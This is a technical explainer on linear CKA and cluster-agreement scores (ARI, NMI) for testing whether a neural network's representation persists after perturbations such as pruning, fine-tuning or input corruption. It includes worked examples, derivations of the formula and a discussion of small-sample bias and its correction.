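# Linear CKA and cluster agreement (ARI, NMI) as tests of whether a neural representation survives perturbation

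## Comparing a network's activations before and after a change

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) and cluster agreement test whether a neural network still represents a set of inputs as it did before someone changed the network or the inputs. CKA measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the pairwise similarities between the network's encodings of the inputs match before and after the change. For cluster agreement, a clustering algorithm groups the encoded inputs before and after the change, and a score such as the adjusted Rand index (ARI) or normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much the two groupings overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of measures for comparing networks, lists learning dynamics, robustness and the effects of model updates among the subjects researchers have studied with such measures.

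### Activations and the activation matrix

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number for the input, its activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The representation is the set of activations a chosen layer produces for a fixed set of inputs.

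Researchers store a layer's activations as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, so 1,000 pictures and a layer of 512 units give 1,000 rows and 512 columns. The matrix from before the change is X, and the one from after it is Y. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019), which brought CKA to neural networks, defines both matrices over the same examples, so row i of X and row i of Y must come from the same input. CKA requires this because it compares the relation between inputs i and j in X with their relation in Y. ARI requires it too, because it depends on whether i and j share a group in both clusterings. If row 7 is a cat in X and a lorry in Y, the score falls even though the network hasn't changed.

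In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the two activation matrices must have the same number of samples but can have different numbers of features (columns). This is convenient because, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out, the hidden units of separately trained networks have no natural correspondence.

### Kinds of perturbation

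A perturbation is any deliberate change to the inputs, activations, weights or training whose effect on the representation someone wants to measure. The common kinds are these:

- Corrupted inputs: a researcher replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, as Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, did to imitate typing errors.
- Noise added to activations: while the network runs, a small random number goes onto every activation of one layer.
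- Pruning: someone deletes a tenth of a layer's units, or sets the smallest weights to zero.
- Fine-tuning: a developer trains a finished language model further on a few thousand medical questions.
- Unlearning: further training aims to remove particular content, such as the text of one novel.
- Concept erasure: a researcher finds the direction in activation space from which a linear classifier reads a property, say grammatical gender, and subtracts it from every activation. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a variant that removes several directions and refits the classifier after each removal.
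- Retraining from another seed: the architecture, data and settings stay as they were, and only the random numbers that govern training differ. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language models BERT and RoBERTa with 20 seeds each.

Corrupting the inputs leaves the weights unchanged, so the same network processes two versions of the same text. Pruning, fine-tuning, unlearning and retraining change the weights but can leave the inputs unchanged, which makes it much easier to keep the rows matched. A comparison can also change both, for example if someone compares a base language model with its chat version and wraps only the chat version's prompt in a template of special markers.

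### Four meanings of persistence

A claim that a representation persists means that some stated property of it is the same after the perturbation, within a stated tolerance. The property can be the coordinates, meaning each unit's activation for each input. It can be the pairwise geometry, so that inputs that were close together stay close and distant ones stay distant. A looser claim is that the inputs still fall into the same groups. Other claims concern usable information, meaning that a classifier can still read a property off the activations, or behaviour, meaning that the network still gives the same answers.

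An example with four pictures and a layer of two units shows how these can differ. Pictures a and b show cats, c and d show dogs, and the perturbation rotates their activations by 90 degrees around the origin.

| Picture | Before (unit 1, unit 2) | After (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a (cat) | 5, 1 | −1, 5 |
| b (cat) | 5, 2 | −2, 5 |
| c (dog) | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| d (dog) | 1, 2 | −2, 1 |

The turn changes every coordinate except picture c's value on unit 2, which is still 1. The distances between pictures stay the same, with a and b still 1 apart and a and c still 4 apart, so any clustering based on distances still puts the cats in one group and the dogs in the other. The information that distinguishes cats from dogs is also still there, but it has moved from unit 1 to unit 2. Before the turn, the rule "unit 1 above 3 means cat" sorted all four pictures correctly. After the turn, every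 picture is classified as a dog under that rule, and the rule "unit 2 above 3 means cat" sorts them correctly.

Whether a rotation of the activations changes the network's behaviour depends on the next layer. If the rotation Q turns the activations X into XQ, and the next layer's weights W become QᵀW, the product is still XW and the output does not change. Kornblith and colleagues note that the next layer can compensate for any invertible linear map in the same way, by applying its inverse. If the next layer keeps its old weights, the output may well be wrong, even though the rotation preserves the geometry exactly.

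*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. An affine map (a linear map plus a shift), fitted to paired activations without labels, restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone corrected about half of the drift, and full recovery needed a further change that distorts distances. In these experiments, the information survived a change of coordinates that only partly preserved the geometry. The paper is a single-author preprint, though it cites a concurrent report of the same drift in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

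A change can also alter a model's behaviour while leaving the usable information in its activations almost intact. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base language models with their post-trained assistant versions. On statements with and without negation, probes could recover the truth with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers, so a test of behaviour would have found a large change where a test of the information found almost none. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a related pattern in which behaviour is suppressed quickly and representations drift slowly. Conversely, Du and Nguyen point out that two models can make identical predictions from different hidden representations.

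CKA compares pairwise geometry, while ARI and NMI compare groupings, which is a looser criterion. If the two dogs in the example moved ten units further from the cats, the groups would stay the same even though the geometry had changed. None of the three scores measures information or behaviour directly, so a claim about what information a model retains or how it behaves also needs support from a probe or a behavioural test.

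### Invariance

A score is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to either matrix does not change the score. Klabunde and colleagues note that such a score cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by that transformation. Choosing a score therefore means deciding which differences to ignore.

CKA does not change when the units are rotated, reflected or reordered (all orthogonal transformations), or when the whole matrix is multiplied by one positive number. Adding a constant to a unit's activations also has no effect, because CKA first centres each column by subtracting that unit's mean. Orthogonal transformations preserve distances and inner products between inputs, so it is natural for a measure of geometry to be unaffected by them.

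Linear CKA can change when an invertible linear map stretches some directions and squashes others. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons not to require a score to be invariant to all such maps. First, they prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a score with that invariance gives the same result for every representation of full rank. Such a score would be useless with 500 inputs and 4,096 units. Second, networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), so the relative scale of directions carries information that a score should preserve. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) incorrectly states that CKA is invariant under invertible linear transformations. Its example is a shift along a shared direction, but that is a translation,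 which centring already removes.

The invariance of ARI and NMI to transformations such as rotation comes mostly from the clustering algorithm. An algorithm that uses only Euclidean distances gives the same groups after the activations are rotated, apart from any random variation in the algorithm itself.

Invariance to rotation can also be the wrong choice. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes have a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", where a rotation destroys what makes the representation useful. Monitoring a model with a fixed probe also requires the coordinates to stay the same, which a high CKA does not guarantee.

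### Choices made before any score

Computing the score at every layer is safer than computing it at only one. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares pre-trained and fine-tuned models at every layer and finds the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the network. A test at a middle layer alone would have missed most of them. Plotting the score against relative depth makes networks with different numbers of layers comparable. Chan and colleagues leave out layer 0 because it directly reflects the changed input.

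A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces one list of activations per token. In the usual design, a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Each row of the matrix can represent either a token or a whole text, and this choice determines what CKA measures. With one row per text, CKA compares relations among texts. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) use one row per token, so their score compares relations among tokens within a query. They compute one CKA for each user query, comparing activations with and without a given system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the query), and average over 100 queries.

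Getting one row per text requires pooling, a rule that turns many token states into one list. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the common rules. Last-token pooling keeps the final state, which is computed from the whole text. Mean pooling averages all states and dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each unit and is more sensitive to outliers. In the paper's tests on company-related text, last-token pooling did best on environmental content and max pooling did best on social and governance content. *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 pooling rules, including averages over only content words or only named entities. Pooling can also use tokens that the model generates. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) pools the states of the 128 generated tokens and by default excludes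 those of the prompt.

Whether a comparison detects a change can depend on the token positions where activations are collected. In the two models for which Laubrock had a checkpoint from each stage of training, the effect of post-training on authorship judgments was located, from the middle layers on, at the positions after the text. Swapping the activations at the text positions between checkpoints did not transfer the effect. A researcher who collected activations only at the text positions in those layers might well have reported that nothing had changed.

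Mean pooling can distort comparisons when the perturbation changes a text's length. Mitra and Kumar model each token state as a shared direction μ plus random variation of size σ. Averaging over n tokens leaves μ unchanged but shrinks the variation to σ/√n, so longer texts lie closer to μ regardless of their content. In four code models, the ratio of lengths alone explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variance in measured similarity between Python and other programming languages. Their result is for cosine similarity. CKA would be unaffected if the variation shrank equally for every text, but typing errors lengthen some texts more than others, so length could still affect it.

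The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of layer, because a score describes only the representation of those inputs. Klabunde and colleagues summarise work by Cui and colleagues in which two random networks obtained a higher CKA than two networks trained for the same task. Similar inputs get similar states in early layers, whatever the network has learned. Klabunde and colleagues also report that drawing the inputs from a different distribution changes CKA significantly. A test of unlearning should therefore include both general web text and text about the targeted content, because the representation of general text could appear almost unchanged even if the targeted content had gone.

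Standardising the features, which means rescaling each unit to the same spread, changes the geometry of a representation because it preserves neither angles nor distances. In the example of the four pictures, it turns the long rectangle into a square, so cat a is as far from cat b as from dog c, and the two groups are gone. Standardising is often harmless for a probe, and *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* standardises each coordinate before fitting one. Standardising X and Y separately also erases any change the perturbation made to the scale of single units. If there is a reason to rescale, using the means and spreads of X for both matrices at least keeps such changes visible.

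### When the rows stop matching

Software rarely complains about mismatched rows, because CKA runs on any two matrices with equal numbers of them. Suppose a typing error turns "cat" into "cst" in "The cat sat on the mat", and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has no entry for "cst" and breaks it in two. The corrupted sentence has seven tokens where the clean one had six. Cutting it to six gives two matrices of equal size with these rows:

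| Row | Clean text | Text with one typo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | cat | c |
| 3 | sat | st |
| 4 | on | sat |
| 5 | the | on |
| 6 | mat | the |

Only row 1 still pairs a word with itself. From row 4 on, the network has read the same words as before, but the score compares "on" with "sat" and "mat" with "the". One wrong letter near the start of a long passage can shift every later row.

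Chan and colleagues tested six kinds of text corruption, with all inputs cut to 128 tokens, and they acknowledge that some of these corruptions can misalign the rows CKA compares. Replacing tokens at random and shuffling them within a window keep the token count the same, but character changes, typing errors, word replacements and synonyms can alter it. In GPT-2, character changes and typing errors gave the lowest CKA, while shuffling kept it comparatively high. They don't treat this ranking as a ranking of damage to the representation, because for the four corruptions that can alter the token count, the score mixes real change with displaced rows. Shuffling creates a less obvious matching problem. Positions still match, but row i inside the window now holds a different token, so the researcher has to decide whether to match rows by position or by token.

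When a change to the text alters the number of tokens, there are several ways to match the rows being compared. Mitra and Kumar align only tokens that appear in the same written form in both texts, and they drop sentence pairs with fewer than three such tokens. This leaves the changed tokens out of the comparison. Pooling each text into one row restores the match but brings back the effect of length. For typing errors, one of the rules in *PoolBench* suggests a better unit, the state at the last piece of each word. "The cst sat on the mat" then has six rows again, each paired with the row for the original word.

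## Computing linear CKA

Linear CKA requires row i of X and row i of Y to come from the same input. It builds one table of similarities between inputs from X and another from Y, then measures how close the two tables are to being proportional. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers arrived at the formula separately, and results from both fields help interpret the score.

### Where the measure comes from

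The inner product of two lists of activations is the sum of their unit-by-unit products. A Gram matrix holds the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, so 1,000 inputs give a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. A kernel is a function that generalises the inner product, for instance by making similarity fall off with distance. The linear kernel is the plain inner product.

In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues introduced kernel alignment in *On Kernel-Target Alignment* as a quick way to choose a kernel for a classifier. Kernel alignment treats two Gram matrices as lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For a two-class task, their ideal Gram matrix has +1 for every pair of inputs in the same class and −1 for every other pair. The closer a kernel's Gram matrix is to this ideal, the better the kernel suits the task.

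Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added the step of subtracting the mean from the features before computing the alignment. In their motivating example, a fraction α of the inputs lies at (−1, 0) and belongs to one class, and the rest lie at (1, 0) and belong to the other. A vertical line separates the classes, so the alignment ought to be 1. With a kernel that adds 1 to each inner product, the uncentred alignment is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which falls to 0.71 when the classes are equally large. The centred alignment is 1 for any mix of the two classes.

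Cortes and colleagues also measured the correlation between alignment and accuracy across various kernels on five datasets. With centring, the correlation was at least 0.94 on all five. Without it, the correlation was almost as high on three datasets, 0.86 on a fourth and −0.45 on the fifth. Omitting the centring therefore often does little harm, but it can give a badly wrong result.

The numerator of centred alignment is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced as a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. With the linear kernel, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of X and every unit of Y. An HSIC of zero implies independence for some richer kernels, but the linear kernel detects only linear relations. For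 example, if one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs and another takes the squares of those values, the first unit determines the second, yet their covariance is zero.

Statisticians had the normalised version decades earlier as the RV coefficient, which Yves Escoufier published in the early 1970s. In *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, Robert and Escoufier (1976) presented it as a measure of how similar two configurations of the same n points are. Food scientists, for example, use it to compare tasters' descriptions of a set of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines. In *Tests of independence and Beyond*, Josse and Holmes (2013) remark that the literature on kernel measures seems to have overlooked the RV coefficient. But Kornblith and colleagues, who took up centred alignment for neural networks in 2019, note that linear CKA and the RV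 coefficient are the same. Results about the RV coefficient therefore apply to linear CKA, including the warning that it tends to be high when there are few inputs and many units.

### The Gram form

The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract from each column of X its mean, and do the same for Y.
2. Form the Gram matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products. Write the sum as ⟨K, L⟩.
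4. Divide by the Frobenius norms of K and L. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖K‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

In one line:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Some software computes the Gram matrices K and L from uncentred features and then centres them by computing HKH and HLH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and n is the number of inputs. This gives the same result as centring the features first. Cortes and colleagues prove that centring either matrix is enough for the numerator, but each norm in the denominator needs its own centred matrix. Published formulas often include the factor 1/(n − 1)² from HSIC, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

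The Gram matrix contains the inner product of each pair of centred points. In the earlier example of four cat and dog pictures, cat a lies at (2, −0.5) after centring and cat b at (2, 0.5), so their inner product is 3.75. The inner product of cat a with dog c is −3.75, and with dog d it is −4.25. Rotating the points by 90 degrees changes none of these values, so K and L are identical and CKA is 1.

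Josse and Holmes give a formula that computes the same score from the squared Euclidean distances between inputs, after centring the table of distances by rows and columns. Anything that preserves all the distances between inputs therefore preserves CKA.

The score cannot exceed 1 because it is a cosine, and it cannot be negative because its numerator is a sum of squares, as the next form of the calculation shows. It is 1 only when K and L are proportional, meaning that the two sets of points coincide after a shift, a rotation or reflection, and a change of overall size. It is 0 only when every unit of X is uncorrelated with every unit of Y. When each representation has a single unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, so a correlation of 0.9 gives a CKA of 0.81 and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25.

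### The feature form

The same number comes from comparing units instead of inputs:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

YᵀX has one row for each unit of Y and one column for each unit of X. Each entry is the product of the two units' centred activations, summed over all inputs.

The two forms agree, which follows from writing ⟨K, L⟩ as the trace of XXᵀYYᵀ, the sum of its diagonal entries. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change its trace, so XXᵀYYᵀ has the same trace as YᵀXXᵀY. The second matrix is YᵀX times its own transpose, so its trace is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. Replacing Y with X gives ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖XᵀX‖, and the same holds for Y, so the denominators agree as well.

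The choice between the two forms depends only on how much computation and memory they need. With n inputs and p units in each representation, forming the two Gram matrices takes about 2n²p multiplications, and forming the three products of the feature form takes about 3np². The feature form therefore needs fewer multiplications when there are more than about one and a half times as many inputs as units. For 50,000 tokens and 4,096 units, it needs about an eighth as many as the Gram form. It saves even more memory, because each Gram matrix would have 2.5 billion entries, while each product of the feature form has about 17 million. For 500 texts and 4,096 units, the Gram form needs about a twelfth as many multiplications as the feature form.

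A program can also compute the feature form in batches, because YᵀX is a sum over inputs. It adds each batch's contribution to the sum and then discards the activations. It must also keep a running total of each column, because it centres the result at the end by subtracting n times the product of the column means. This subtraction loses precision when the means are much larger than the variation around them. Using 64-bit numbers, or computing the means in a first pass, avoids the problem.

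### A worked example with 100 inputs

Suppose a layer has two units and 100 inputs, with 25 inputs at each of the four points (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both columns already have a mean of zero. Change A sets the second unit to zero for every input. Change B divides the first unit's activations by 3 and multiplies the second's by 3, so the inputs at (3, 1) move to (1, 3).

The table lists the inner product of an input at (3, 1) with inputs at each of the four points, before and after the changes.

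| Position of the other input | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| (3, −1) | 8 | 9 | −8 |
| (−3, 1) | −8 | −9 | 8 |
| (−3, −1) | −10 | −9 | −10 |

Inputs at the other three points have the same pattern, so each row of the table represents 2,500 of the 10,000 entries in the Gram matrix. For change A, the numerator is 2,500 × (90 + 72 + 72 + 90) = 810,000. The norms are √820,000 = 905.5 before the change and 900 after.

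CKA for change A = 810,000 / (905.5 × 900) = 0.994

For change B, two of the four products are negative, and the numerator is 2,500 × (100 − 64 − 64 + 100) = 180,000. Both norms are 905.5.

CKA for change B = 180,000 / 820,000 = 0.22

The feature form gives the same results with less work. XᵀX has 900 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After change B, YᵀX has 300 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so its squared entries sum to 300² + 300² = 180,000.

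The score hardly changes under change A, which destroys whatever the second unit encoded. Change B loses no information, since multiplying the first unit by 3 and dividing the second by 3 restores every activation, but it lowers the score to 0.22.

The example also shows how forgetting to centre can inflate CKA. Suppose we add 10 to all of the first unit's activations, both before and after change B. Centring removes this constant, so CKA is still 0.22. Without centring, the formula gives 0.96, because the large shared component dominates every inner product. Mitra and Kumar model token states as sharing one common direction, which suggests that this mistake would matter in language models.

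### Each direction counts by its variance

A decomposition of the Gram matrices explains the gap between the two scores. Any centred Gram matrix is a weighted sum of simple pieces, one for each principal component:

XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ  and  YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ

The eigenvector uᵢ lists the positions of all the inputs along the i-th component of X, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along that component, times n − 1. The vectors wⱼ and the values μⱼ play the same roles for Y. The entrywise product of the pieces uᵢuᵢᵀ and wⱼwⱼᵀ sums to (uᵢᵀwⱼ)², which gives the form that Kornblith and colleagues derive:

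CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢᵀwⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Since the columns have a mean of zero, (uᵢᵀwⱼ)² is the squared correlation between component i of X and component j of Y. Linear CKA adds up these squared correlations over all pairs of components, weighting each by the product of the two components' variances. If the representation has barely changed, a component has about the same variance in X and Y, so one with ten times the variance of another gets about a hundred times the weight.

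In the worked example, the eigenvalues before the change are 900 and 100. The second unit carries a tenth of the variance, but when the representation is compared with itself, that unit contributes only 10,000 of the 820,000 in the numerator (1.2 per cent). Change A removes only that contribution. Change B leaves the correlations intact but swaps the eigenvalues, so the numerator becomes 900 × 100 + 100 × 900 = 180,000. How much this weighting hides or exaggerates changes in real networks depends on how unequal their variances are.

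Older measures differ from CKA mainly in how they weight components. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones and averages the results. In the version that averages squared correlations, every pair of components has the same weight, whatever its variance. Linear regression of X on Y weights pairs by the variance in X alone. In the example, CCA gives change B the maximum score of 1 and change A a score of 0.5, because change A leaves one canonical correlation at 1 and reduces the other to 0. CCA and CKA therefore rank the two changes in opposite order.

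Kornblith and colleagues used the eigenvectors to see where two image classifiers, trained from different random starts, agree on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The Gram matrices of the two networks acted similarly on the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, but this agreement covered far fewer dimensions than the layers had. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA and still differ in most of the available directions.

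### Why rotation leaves the score alone and stretching does not

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation. Then QQᵀ is the identity, and replacing Y by YQ gives the Gram matrix

(YQ)(YQ)ᵀ = YQQᵀYᵀ = YYᵀ

Rotating Y leaves its Gram matrix L unchanged, so any score computed from L stays the same. The same argument applies to X, and the two rotations can differ. Multiplying Y by a positive number c multiplies L by c². The numerator and the norm of L are both multiplied by c², so the factor cancels.

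For a general invertible matrix A, the new Gram matrix is YAAᵀYᵀ, and AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity only if A is a rotation combined with uniform scaling. Every invertible linear map is a rotation, then a separate stretch along each axis, then another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. The last rotation has no effect, by the argument above. The first rotation determines which directions are stretched, and stretching changes the variance along those directions and therefore their weights in the score. CKA falls whenever the new Gram matrix is not proportional to the old one.

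Standardising the units is a common case. If both units' activations for the four cat and dog pictures are rescaled to the same spread and compared with the originals, CKA is 0.75, even though the pictures and the network are the same. Josse and Holmes say it is crucial to know how the data were preprocessed before interpreting the coefficient.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score with this sensitivity, partly because they proved that a score unchanged by all invertible linear maps is useless for very wide layers. If X and Y both have rank n, adding suitable rows turns each into a square invertible matrix, and these two matrices give an invertible A with XA = Y. A score unchanged by A therefore can't be used to distinguish X from Y.

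They also argue that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, makes progress first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, even in a purely linear network. When training stops early, the solution therefore depends on the scale of the inputs. Stretching the activations can change the result of later training, even if the next layer could undo the stretch. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* adds the case of batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit during training. Batch normalisation is an invertible linear operation that changes how a network behaves, so it isn't clear that a score should ignore it.

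These arguments are strongest for networks that are still learning. In a trained network, CKA drops when a representation is stretched along some directions, even if the next layer exactly undoes the stretch. A low CKA after pruning or fine-tuning can therefore come from a harmless stretch rather than lost information. Fitting a new probe to Y would help distinguish the two.

### The layer-matching experiment

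To test whether CKA's weighting is useful, Kornblith and colleagues used pairs of representations whose correct match was known in advance. They trained ten small convolutional image classifiers on CIFAR-10, all with the same ten-layer architecture but different random starts. For each layer of one network, they searched another network for the layer with the highest similarity score. A good similarity measure should pick the layer at the same depth. They repeated the search across all the networks, leaving out the output layer, and reported how often each measure identified the correct layer. Guessing among the nine remaining layers would succeed about 11 per cent of the time.

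They compared CKA with linear regression, CCA and two variants of CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the smallest principal components before applying CCA, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the canonical correlations that account for more of one representation. They later repeated the experiment on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. Each encoder has twelve sublayers of equal width, and activations can come from four positions within a sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformers, it gives the lowest and highest percentages across the four positions.

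| Score | Image classifier | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel (width 0.4) | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
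| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |

On the image classifiers, linear CKA was almost always right, while the CCA methods were at best slightly better than guessing. Changing how many components SVCCA keeps did not make it accurate. HSIC, which is CKA without the division by the norms, was right only 22.2 per cent of the time, so much of CKA's accuracy depends on the normalisation. A Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance, was no more accurate than the linear one when its width was 0.4 times the median distance between inputs. At 0.2 times the median, its accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent.

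The Transformer results are much less one-sided. Every score passed the test, and linear CKA beat CCA with mean squared correlation at only one of the four positions. At the residual position, where each sublayer's output is added to the network's running sum, linear CKA found 73.6 per cent of the matches and CCA found 95.2 per cent. Researchers often collect activations from language models at this position, so the near-perfect figure from image classifiers is a poor guide to CKA's accuracy there. The one position where linear CKA did better comes after an operation that rescales each unit separately. The rescaling raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent and left CCA's unchanged, because CCA is invariant to such rescaling.

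Ranking layers is also easier than testing whether a representation persists. To pick the right layer, a score only has to be higher there than elsewhere, whether the values are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.98. The matching experiment therefore gives no threshold above which a representation counts as unchanged.

In the same work, Kornblith and colleagues compared CKA with an independent measurement. They made an image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and its accuracy fell. By CKA, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and the accuracy of these classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. In this case, high CKA between layers coincided with no further gain in accuracy.

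Network width also affects the score. When Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of equal width from different random starts, CKA between them rose towards 1 as the layers became wider, and early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than later ones. A CKA of 0.9 between two retrained networks can therefore be ordinary for one width or layer depth and unusual for another.

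## Correcting CKA for small samples and wide layers

Wide layers can raise CKA even between unrelated representations. If two matrices of 512 rows and 4,096 columns hold independent random numbers, their linear CKA is about 0.89. With 10,000 rows, it is about 0.29. A score from a few hundred inputs is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher removes or measures this bias.

### Why unrelated data score above zero

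The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices K and L. The i-th diagonal entry of each matrix is the squared length of input i's centred activations, so it is never negative. When the formula multiplies K and L entry by entry, the n diagonal products add up to a positive number even for unrelated data. The off-diagonal products of unrelated data vary in sign and roughly cancel.

Suppose each representation has p units, all independent and with variance 1. A diagonal entry is then about p, while an off-diagonal entry is typically about √p in size. The numerator of CKA is about np². Each squared norm is about np² from the diagonal plus n²p from everything else, so the ratio is about p/(p + n). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* quotes a slightly more exact formula, which Smilde and colleagues worked out for the RV coefficient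 in 2008. For two matrices of equal width it reduces to:

CKA of unrelated data ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

| Inputs (n) | 512 units | 4,096 units |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

If the widths differ, each matrix contributes a factor of √(p/(p + n + 1)) with its own p, and the expected score is the product of the two factors.

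The feature form of CKA leads to the same conclusion. In a finite sample, two unrelated units almost never have a covariance of exactly zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the squared covariance of two such units averages 1/(n − 1) when both have variance 1. Because squares are never negative, these small values add up over all pairs of units, and two layers of 4,096 units each have 16.8 million pairs between them.

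Related data suffer from the same inflation, which is the more serious problem for a before-and-after test. Gröger and colleagues consider two representations that share a signal and each add their own noise. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the shared signal is. Extending the approximation to their case gives:

measured CKA ≈ c + (1 − c)b

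Here c is the score that unlimited inputs would give, and b is the score of unrelated data. With 512 inputs and 4,096 units, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as about 0.92 and a true CKA of 0.9 as about 0.99, so a perturbation that destroyed most of the geometry could be mistaken for a mild one.

Real activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so calculating the bias from the number of units overestimates it. The argument above still works with the effective dimension, (Σλ)²/Σλ², in place of p, where the λ are the variances along the principal components. This equals p when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. In the earlier worked example, the two units had variances of 9 and 1, so the effective dimension is 100/82, or about 1.2. A layer of 4,096 units with an effective dimension of 20 would have a bias of about 0.04 at 512 inputs,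 not 0.89. But the effective dimension differs between layers, and a perturbation can change it, so subtracting a fixed amount based on the number of units is unreliable.

### Random matrices and brain recordings

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* measures the bias first on random numbers and then on real recordings. In the random test, both matrices had 1,024 rows. One had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Standard CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while a debiased version correctly stayed near zero. By the approximation, the standard score should rise from about 0.07 to about 0.71 over this range. It would approach 1 only if both matrices had far more columns than rows.

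The brain recordings came from people looking at photographs of objects. Three people viewed 720 images during functional MRI (fMRI), and three viewed 1,854 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head. The same paper compares these recordings with the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, given the same images. Each comparison has two controls. One shuffles the rows of the brain data, so the response to a chair might be paired with the classifier's activations for a dog. The other replaces the brain data with random numbers.

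Standard CKA gave high scores for the random numbers. Correctly paired fMRI data scored only slightly higher than shuffled data, and for MEG there was no difference. Without these controls, a researcher could have concluded that both classifiers encode images much as the brain does. Debiased CKA was zero for both controls and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data. It also reproduced a pattern known from earlier research, in which early visual areas best match early layers and later areas match later layers. It showed no match for MEG, though the paper notes that cleaner data or different preprocessing might reveal one.

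Another test shuffled progressively more of the rows. The debiased CKA score fell gradually for the primary visual cortex, where it had indicated a match, but did not change for a later area where it had indicated none.

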